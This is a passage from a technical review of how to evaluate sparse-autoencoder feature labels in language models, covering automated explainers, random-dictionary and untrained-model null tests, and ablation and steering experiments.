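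McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often, but hasn't measured this either. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a method that doesn't depend on identical wording, comparing how similar the decoder directions of 2,000 Llama-3.1-8B features are with how similar their explanations are. When two features have very different directions but nearly the same explanation, a label may be bad. Different directions can also respond to the same concept, so both features' examples need to be read to tell. For such pairs, the paper finds that the labels on Neuronpedia tend to be broader than those of its own explainer.

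### Errors that explainer and scorer share

Most scores rely on one language model to judge another's explanation, and both models may overlook the same pattern, such as recurring line breaks or word fragments. They may also interpret a vague phrase such as "technical contexts" in the same way, so the scorer predicts well from a label that would be of little use to a person. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that the usual method also makes it hard to separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the models explained and scored it.

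Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool, to distinguish bad features from bad descriptions. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each generated an explanation for every feature, and each explanation received detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

The tool also measures how much the three explainers agree. A program splits the explanations into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. Each phrase scores 1 if its group includes phrases from all three explainers, 0.5 if it includes phrases from two, and 0 otherwise. If two explainers write "legal terms" and the third writes "formal tone", the agreement is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33.

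Three experts used the tool to sort features into five categories. They first compared pairs of features with similar decoder directions, looking for concepts that the SAE had split arbitrarily. For the remaining features, they compared the explanations with 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the activation range. When no explanation fitted, they looked for a pattern that the explainers had missed, and blamed the feature only if they found none. Otherwise, they blamed the description. Each expert spent about two hours labelling 138 to 168 items, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest of the dictionary.

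| Category | Meaning | Fault lies with | Features, by expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | SAE | 57, 18, 42 |
| Well-explained | The explanations match the examples | – | 8,403, 7,567, 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a word fragment | Explainer | 70, 1,187, 820 |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 731, 243, 590 |
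| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | SAE | 7,123, 7,369, 7,613 |

The experts agreed that noisy features were the main problem, but their counts for missed syntax differed by a factor of 17. One expert said surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones, so some "noisy" features may follow a subtle format cue. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that features with several meanings, or with a clearer effect on the output than on the input, may be labeled noisy.

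To check the judgements, one of the researchers and a language model separately categorised 233 features, and the researcher then decided the final labels. A rule that used only the scores and decoder similarities identified 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained. The individual experts, with results from their classifiers included, identified 67–87%. This is direct evidence that an explanation can get an acceptable score when people see no pattern to explain. However, the rule accepted average scores above 0.35, although Kim and colleagues say guessing would score 0.5, so a stricter threshold might have caught more of the noisy features.

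The experts were better at finding the main type of fault than at diagnosing individual features. Their handmade labels had an average F1 score of 0.60–0.65 over the five categories (1 is perfect), compared with 0.23–0.29 for the classifiers' labels. The score-only rule reached 0.36, and the three experts combined reached 0.62. These figures are approximate because the reference labels reflect one researcher's reading of the categories.

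Three explainers can agree because they make the same mistake, just as an explainer and a scorer can. Their agreement can also influence the people checking the explanations. One expert read the points of agreement before the examples and later reversed three judgements. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend studying the examples first. Llama was both explainer and scorer in their tests, so it would have been useful to add a scorer from a different model family.

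### Explainers that run their own tests

An agentic explainer can test its ideas on the model before settling on a label, whereas an ordinary explainer writes its label once, with no feedback on whether it is right. In SAGE, built by Han and colleagues, GPT-5 reads the ten strongest examples of a feature and proposes several explanations. It writes a test sentence for each one, and a program runs the sentence through the model and SAE and returns the activations. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or rewords the explanation, or tries another sentence. It can accept more than one explanation, so SAGE can describe features with several meanings.

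Testing an explanation on new text can reveal negative examples that don't appear among the feature's strongest activations. Neuronpedia described one Qwen3-4B feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". It also tested a Gemma-2-2B feature that activates on thread locks in program code, and found that a sentence about a door lock did not activate it.

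Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with those from Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the ten original examples. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score. The table shows their results averaged over four layers of each model.

| Model | Generative accuracy: Neuronpedia / SAGE | Predictive accuracy: Neuronpedia / SAGE |
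|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 / 0.40 | 0.66 / 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.74 |

Average generative accuracy almost doubles, from 0.30 to 0.59, while predictive accuracy rises from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy is the measure closest to how SAGE refines an explanation, which is by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. It also favours narrow labels. If a feature fires on "can't" and on several unrelated words, the label "can't" could still get a perfect generative score. The sample is also small, at ten features per layer and 120 in total. At layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, SAGE's explanations reached a generative accuracy of only 0.23 and didn't improve predictive accuracy.

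An explanation based on a spurious correlation can also pass a test. To test "formal writing" on the "hereby" feature, GPT-5 might well write "The parties hereby agree", which would activate the feature and let the wrong explanation pass. The remedy is to require tests that separate the competing explanations, such as a formal sentence without "hereby" and a casual one with it. SAGE instructs GPT-5 to include at least one hypothesis about what doesn't activate the feature, but GPT-5 still chooses which alternatives to consider. SAGE also starts from the ten examples that activate the feature most strongly, so it may never find what causes weaker activations.

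### Figures to report with a score

A report of a score should include enough detail for readers to judge how difficult the test was. At a minimum, it should give the source and number of the negative examples, and separate results for random texts, texts on the same topic and texts with the same words. An average over the three would hide that the explanation "formal writing" fails on contracts.

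The activating texts need a similar description, including which part of the activation range they came from. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests stating what share of all activations each group of examples represents. A reader who sees "0.4% of activations" beside the examples knows not to generalise from them.

Precision should refer to ordinary text, and calculating it requires the feature's firing rate and the number of random negatives. For the feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, "precision at least 23%, based on 1,000 random negatives without an error" is more informative than "accuracy 95%". The 23% figure assumes that the explanation catches 90% of the feature's firings, as estimated.

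A report of agreement between explainers is more useful if it names the models and the examples each one saw, because explainers given the same 20 excerpts can't detect what those excerpts leave out. Scores also need a baseline, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports nearly the same interpretability score for random baselines (0.87) as for trained SAEs (0.90).

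## Comparing with random dictionaries and untrained models

Random baselines scored nearly as high as trained SAEs (0.87 versus 0.90). If a dictionary that couldn't have found the model's own concepts scores as well as a trained SAE, a high average score isn't evidence that the SAE has found them, though researchers often treat it that way. How much we can conclude from these scores depends on how random the baselines were.

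### The logic of a null test

A null test runs the same analysis on something that can't have the property in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that SAEs and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives.

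The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

odds after the test = odds before × (pass rate of learned features) / (pass rate of null features)

Suppose 90% of features that represent something the model learned would pass a test, and 87% of features from a random baseline would too. The ratio of these pass rates is 1.03, so if a feature initially has a 50% probability of representing something the model learned, passing raises that to 51%. If 60% of learned features and 3% of baseline features would pass a harder test, the ratio is 20, and passing raises the probability from 50% to 95%.

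A trained dictionary may tie with a baseline even if it learned something, because the baseline may contain learned parts or the test may be too coarse to tell good dictionaries from bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used synthetic data to check several common benchmarks. Classifiers given 16 SAE features detected single known features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The spurious correlation removal benchmark measures how much bias a classifier loses when researchers ablate the features linked to a misleading cue. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

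### Known features in synthetic data

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* begins with data for which the right answer is known. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions f_i in 100 dimensions and built each activation from a few of them:

x = Σ b_i c_i f_i

Here b_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so their errors can't be due to a narrow dictionary or a wrong L0.

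When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 316,000 activations to one in 16. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

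Those few features matter disproportionately, because with these frequencies the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences. But unless many learned directions duplicate each other, around 90% of them don't closely match any true feature, which is a problem for anyone reading labels at random from the dictionary.

The researchers argue that correlated features would make recovery harder still. In one respect, though, features may be harder to recover from their data than from a real model's activations. If 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, their overlaps add noise of about √(20/100) = 0.45 to any other feature's score, compared with a signal of about 1. For 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the noise would be about 0.26. TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so recovery was possible, but TopK had no such advantage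 on real activations.

In other synthetic tests, SAEs have reconstructed data well without learning the right directions. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs that reconstructed their data almost perfectly. None recovered the whole dictionary, and the median cosine between a true feature and its closest match was 0.5–0.7. These SAEs activated about ten times as many features as the data contained, so too little sparsity may explain some of the failure.

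### Three partly random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to activate each feature.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.
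- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when features fire stay random. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main comparison uses BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Single-feature probing measures how accurately the best feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, identifies texts that contain it (guessing would score 0.5). Causal editing transfers feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still state that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

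| Dictionary | Explained variance | Interpretability | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.87 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | about 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract's comparisons use two different baselines. The figures for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAE; the main text gives 0.88) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the figure for probing (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder. Neither baseline alone comes close to the trained SAE on all three tests.

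The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is also too strong. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With only three training seeds per comparison, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

Chanin repeatedly tested one public SAE for the same layer, which gives a way to judge the small gaps. Two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 in single-feature probing, or 0.016 in interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. By this standard, the frozen decoder's probing gap of 0.029 could be noise, but the soft-frozen decoder's interpretability gap of 0.02–0.03 probably isn't.

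Some of the ties in causal editing are at scores near 0.5. An edit that changes nothing would score about the same, because it fails completely on the target fact and preserves everything else. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen decoder for Llama explained none of the variance and was no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. These results provide almost no evidence about whether training helps, because the trained SAEs could barely perform the task either.

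The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for checking a label, because a label describes when a feature fires and this is the baseline that randomises when features fire. It is clearly worse than a trained SAE, but about 30% of its features got interpretability scores above 0.7, even though the patterns they respond to were not learned. The test used random negatives, so the gap might be wider with hard ones.

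### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it allows a rotation of 37 degrees. How much this helps depends on how far the nearest random start is from a useful direction. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2,304 ≈ 0.02. With 73,728 random starts, the nearest one to any given target will have a cosine of about 0.09. If it then rotates straight towards the target until its cosine with the start is τ, its cosine with the target becomes

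τ × 0.09 + √(1 − τ²) × √(1 − 0.09²)

For τ = 0.8, this is about 0.67, assuming uniformly random starts and a target unrelated to them. The paper doesn't calculate this value, but it does calculate that the chance of a random target lying within 0.8 of any start is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is good reason to think no direction can match the target exactly, but it doesn't rule out a partial match. A cosine of 0.67 is about 32 times the typical value for random directions.

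The paper also tested stricter limits. The table combines those results with the estimated best cosine. The last row is the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which corresponds to τ = 1. (The frozen decoder in the previous table has directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations.)

| Minimum cosine with the start (τ) | Estimated best cosine with a target | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
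|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Probing scores hardly change with the limit on how far the directions can move, which supports the paper's argument that a large random dictionary will contain some features that correlate with a concept by chance. But the causal editing score falls from 0.728 to 0.562 when the directions can't move at all, so the tie in editing depends on the part of each direction that the SAE learned.

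The soft-frozen decoder is better described as a partly trained SAE. Ordinary training passes through a similar stage. After 10% of training, one JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their initial directions. The researchers suggest that SAEs gain most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

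The result is still a problem for the editing benchmark because a high score doesn't guarantee accurate directions. Recovery in the synthetic test required a cosine above 0.8, so a direction with a cosine of 0.67 wouldn't count as recovering its target. Yet a dictionary limited to such directions can edit facts as well as a fully trained one. A high score does seem to require directions that are better than random.

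The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version concludes more narrowly that current metrics are not enough to show that they do. The evidence supports this conclusion much better.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another null test trains SAEs on a language model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. One version was the model at the very start of training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these also replaced the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens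 when they enter the model, while the other kept the trained embeddings.

They also included a control that should fail, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred.

Heap and colleagues used fuzzing to score explanations for 100 features from each SAE. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction was also broadly similar. The gap in explanation scores was larger for small models such as Pythia-70M, so the scores sometimes distinguish trained models from randomised ones.

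The entropy of a feature's activation over tokens distinguished them better. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that features there depend less on individual tokens. In randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues also calculated entropy only from the strongest examples, which may miss tokens that activate a feature weakly.

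An untrained model can produce features with sensible labels because it still receives structured text. Each token has a fixed embedding, even if that embedding is random, and a random network passes on much of this information. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on the word "file", and "the word 'file'" is then a correct explanation. The noise control removes the describable features because it removes the fixed link between word and vector.

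Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show why random weights don't destroy this structure. Suppose an input is a sparse combination z of directions D, plus a little noise ε. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

The output combines new directions WD, but z is unchanged and therefore just as sparse. Real networks also have non-linear steps. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network seemed to make it sparser, so the network may create some of the structure that an SAE finds. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving existing sparsity or adding to it matters more in transformers.

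Sparse words are particular to language. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork needn't correspond to any rare symbol in the input, so the input's statistics are less help in finding it.

### Replies and later evidence

Much of the criticism of Heap and colleagues' result is about the scoring method. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread, one commenter argues that the scores are similar because SAEs on random models still have single-token features, which are the easiest kind to explain. The low entropy in randomised models fits this explanation. Another commenter bets that features from random models are much worse, but doesn't test it.

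The thread also quotes a similar control from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. An SAE trained on a one-layer model with random weights had many single-token features, as well as features that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code. The researchers couldn't find sensible explanations for the second kind. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

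*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares trained and random dictionaries on tasks without written labels. It uses SAE features to match corresponding items, such as biomedical terms, and gives rare features more weight. The control replaces the trained encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 features) and similar average sparsity. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.10–0.13 higher. This measure gives 1 when the right match comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's unprocessed activations on every task.

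The control wasn't perfectly matched, since 11% of the random features never fired in a calibration sample. But the gap is good evidence that SAE training can find useful structure that a random encoder misses. The gap doesn't validate any label, because the matching uses many features together and doesn't use their explanations.

### Average scores and single features

Null tests mainly weaken the argument that a high average score shows the model has learned concepts. Individual explanations can still be true. For example, "the word 'file'" can perfectly describe when a feature of an untrained model fires, which is the first of the four claims a label can make. The same explanation is no less accurate for a feature of a trained model, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything about files from training.

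A feature that has passed word tests, format tests and hard negatives needs a comparison with null features that have faced the same tests. If b of n null features do at least as well, the estimated probability of such a result under the null is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + n)

With 99 null features and no successes, p is 0.01. The average score of either dictionary doesn't enter into this.

The null features must also go through the same selection. A researcher who picked the best of 16,384 SAE features for a concept should compare it with the best of 16,384 random features, not with a typical one. Each random search gives only one null result, so reaching p = 0.05 takes 19 searches in which the best random feature scores below the SAE feature. The researcher should score both the SAE feature and the random ones on texts that weren't used to select them.

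A small p-value rules out only the null hypothesis that the researcher tested. The "wait" feature would identify reasoning texts much better than random features would, but "reasoning" would still be the wrong label.

### A minimal control

For a new SAE design, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds if possible, and comparing the results on each metric separately. Training one SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU, so training all three baselines once would take about 36 hours.

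Someone checking a label in an existing SAE can use random encoder directions without training anything:

1. **Draw random directions.** Draw as many as the number of SAE features searched, uniformly from all directions. In the paper's experiments, frozen encoders with directions matched to the activations' covariance usually did worse, and a weak baseline is too easy to beat.
2. **Match the firing rates.** Compute each direction's dot product with the model's activations, and set its threshold so that it fires on the same share of tokens as the SAE feature under test. A single threshold for all directions would leave some always silent.
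3. **Repeat the selection and labelling.** Choose a random feature by the same ranking and on the same texts, then give its examples to the same explainer.
4. **Repeat the tests.** Use the same scorer, the same kinds of hard negatives, and the same word and format checks. Report both results, along with each feature's entropy over tokens.

Comparing an SAE feature with random directions in the trained model's activations shows whether the feature does better than those directions. It can't show whether the model's training mattered, because both are computed from trained activations. Testing the effect of training requires a second SAE, trained on a copy of the model with randomised weights. If the second SAE has a feature that fires on the same texts, the original feature's label may still be correct, but the text alone is enough to explain the feature.

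## Testing whether the feature affects the output

A feature can fire on exactly the texts that its label describes and still have no effect on the model's output. Later layers may not use the feature's direction, or other features may carry the same information. Conversely, a feature's effect on the output can be easier to describe than the texts it fires on, as with the "reputation" feature discussed earlier. Comparing activations on different texts therefore tests whether a feature fires with a concept, but not whether it affects the output.

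To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers change its activation and run the rest of the model on the result. Ablation removes the feature by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a set of texts. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

The obvious way to ablate a feature is to encode the activation with the SAE, set the feature to zero, decode, and give the model the result. But this also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. In an invented example, the model gives the correct next word a logit (the score that determines its probability) of 10. Replacing the activation with its SAE reconstruction lowers the logit to 7, and setting the feature to zero as well lowers it to 6.8. Comparing 6.8 with 10 makes the feature's effect look like 3.2, but 3 of that comes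 from the reconstruction error.

The remedy is to add the error back. If z holds the original feature activations and z' the edited ones, the edited activation is

h' = (D z' + b) + [h − (D z + b)] = h + D(z' − z)

The first part is the new reconstruction, and the part in square brackets is the original error. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, with this error included, the intervention changes only the targeted features. Ablating feature i alone gives h' = h − zᵢ dᵢ, and steering it by s gives h' = h + s dᵢ.

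The error is often large enough to matter. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small model, and that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

The error may contain part of the concept, so keeping it can leave the model with much of the same information even after a correctly labelled feature is ablated. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept.

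### Discovery scores and intervention effects

Researchers usually find features with observational scores, such as correlations or Cohen's d, which they compute without changing the model. These scores don't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two coordinates of the activation, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every text a researcher collects. The output could be x₂, x₁ or 5x₁ − 4x₂. All three formulas give the same output on these texts, so no correlation or significance test can distinguish them. But raising x₁ by 1 without changing x₂ would change the output by 0, 1 or 5, respectively.

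Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit moves the activation in a direction in which the activations on the observed texts don't vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. They assume little about how the output depends on the activation. More texts help only if their activations vary in that direction.

Anyone with access to the model can estimate the effect from its gradient, which describes how quickly the output changes as each number in the activation changes. If F is the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(h) is the edit, then

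estimated effect = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

For an ablation, Δ(h) is −zᵢ dᵢ at every position where the researcher removes the feature. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every feature.

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks, including naming capitals, adding numbers and finding antonyms. They compared the gradient estimate with a probe, here a linear regression of the output on the feature's score at the last position in the prompt. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the gradient estimate almost exactly matched the real effect of a small steering step, while the probe coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times that effect.

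One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B continues with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An observational method that allows for correlations between features had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter of the size. The 23rd feature had therefore been lowering the probability of the correct answer.

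The example is illustrative rather than typical. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient method to come out ahead. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability of the correct answer by only 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points.

The results for all single-feature ablations are better evidence. The gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe does worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time, because it uses only the last position. If a feature doesn't fire there, the probe predicts no change, and Guo and colleagues count that as wrong. Probes that average over all positions avoid most of this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite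 sign to the gradient estimate for 16–54% of the selected features.

These results are limited because the main comparisons stay within the matched groups of prompts described earlier, none of which has more than eleven prompts. Differences between eleven activations span at most ten directions, while an activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions at each position. It is unsurprising, then, that more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts' activations varied. Larger groups would cover more directions, but perhaps still not the one the edit uses.

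The gradient estimate also assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. It remained useful for steering steps as large as a feature's highest recorded activation. At five times that size, it was off by more than half its own value for about 65–74% of the features that the observational method had selected. Ablating many features at once can cause the same problem. On the prompt about Italy, the summed estimates for two sets of ten features predicted that the correct answer would become more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

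A further test covered 28 combinations of model and task. In all of them, features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation. Their advantage over features chosen by the method from the "Turkish" example was less certain. A feature with a large effect can have the wrong label, so the researcher still has to check what it responds to.

### Removing features for single words

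Features for a single word are useful for comparing interventions because there is little doubt about their correct labels. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* looks for features whose decoder direction is much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. It ablates each feature wherever that feature fires and records the change in the token's logit. The controls are other features from the same SAE with a similar average activation.

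Ablating the single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 tests, each of which covered one layer of one SAE. The paper calls this evidence that the features are necessary, but many of the effects are very small. With the public GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. If the other logits stay the same, these changes lower the odds of the token by about 2% and 23%. Early features influenced later layers more than they directly influenced the output.

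The kind of token also matters. The last column of this table converts the average change in the logit into a change in odds.

| Kind of token | Average change in logit | Features with a change above 0.1 in size | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 58% | −41% |
| Function words, such as "the" | −0.220 | 38% | −20% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% | −7% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 13% | −6% |
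| Abbreviations | −0.033 | 9% | −3% |

These figures don't measure every effect a word feature might have. If a feature fires on the word "bank", the test measures whether the model becomes less likely to write "bank" again immediately afterwards. The feature may matter more for predicting other words, such as "account", which the test doesn't measure.

The results also depend on the SAE. The paper counts a token as recovered if its rank among the model's predictions, read off at the same layer, stays within twice its original value after the ablation. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, 96–98% of tokens recovered, compared with 62–71% for GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. The paper interprets high recovery as redundancy, meaning that other features supply the same information.

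The full results for LlamaScope come from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, so the models differ as well as the SAEs, although the abstract presents the difference as one between SAEs for the same model. GemmaScope SAEs on a third model, Gemma-3-1B, had a recovery rate of 91%, which also suggests that the model matters.

A better comparison matched 627 tokens between two types of SAE on the same Gemma models. Ablating BatchTopK features disturbed later layers more than ablating GemmaScope features for the same tokens. The SAEs' different activation functions don't seem to be the cause, because a test that varied only the activation function found a difference in the opposite direction. Agreement between SAE types was 93% for specialised terms and 29% for function words. A researcher who has shown that a feature for "not" matters in one SAE should therefore repeat the test before claiming the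 same about another.

### Reading the effect from the weights

An output-based explanation describes what a feature makes the model write, not what activates it. The simplest version uses the unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the model's final activation into a logit for every token. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by this matrix gives a score for each token:

output scores = Norm(dᵢ) W_U

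Norm is the scaling that the model applies just before this step. The feature should make the highest-scoring tokens more likely. Gur-Arieh and others (2025) add such information to the usual labelling procedure, in which a language model still writes the explanation.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses the weights without any example texts or explainer. It also compares each feature's encoder direction with the token embeddings to indicate which tokens should activate the feature. One feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B has "your" and its equivalents in several other languages as its top output tokens. Another has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

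Liu and Deng count a list of tokens as coherent if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores are concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had a coherent list of output tokens. That share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in early layers had a coherent output list, compared with more than half in the last layer. Input lists showed the reverse pattern. A list of output tokens is therefore unlikely to help much in labelling a feature from an early layer of Llama.

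To test the lists, they ablated 100 features with coherent lists at each of several layers. They measured how much each ablation changed the logit of the feature's top token on the text that activated the feature most strongly. Each feature was paired with a control feature that fired at the same position and had a similar size but lacked a coherent list. The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for features with coherent lists and from 0.02 to 0.13 for controls.

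The gap is this large partly because of how the test was designed. Ablating a direction that points towards a token's logit will usually change that logit, especially in late layers, and Liu and Deng measured the change where the feature was most active. The result supports the token lists only as descriptions of direct effects. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can also change which earlier words the next attention layer attends to without promoting any recognisable token, and a list of tokens would miss that.

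### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. For example, steering the "wait" feature can make a model's answers look more thoughtful. To test for this, the researcher can steer the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait". If the answers stop looking thoughtful, the effect depended on the word. It also helps to measure what the label predicts, such as whether the answers are correct, rather than how the text looks.

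An edit can also affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which Makelov and others call an interpretability illusion. In the toy case from the first section, the output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, and input A's activation is (2, 0, 1). Copying a component of A's activation into another input's activation opened such a pathway.

Ablation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that an SAE has learned the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as a feature, with an activation of √2 on A, so that it contributes (1, 1, 0). Ablating it gives

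(2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1)

Before the ablation, the output on A came entirely from the third coordinate, and the rest of the activation cancelled the feature's contribution to the second. The ablation removes only the feature's side of that cancellation, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and the feature misleadingly looks essential.

One check is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and repeat the edit. Here that leaves (0, 1, 0). A is zero along this direction, so copying or ablating its component does nothing. A genuine effect would have survived the removal. This check is easiest inside an MLP layer, where a single weight matrix reads the neurons' activations. Many later layers read the residual stream, so it is harder to find a direction there that affects none of them. A researcher can instead check whether the edited activations are about as close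 to real ones as real ones are to each other.

Researchers can reduce the risk of an unrealistic edit by setting the feature to its value on a matched real text instead of a multiple of its highest recorded activation. But an edit that uses a natural value can still mislead if it creates an unnatural combination of values, as the edit that copied A's component did.

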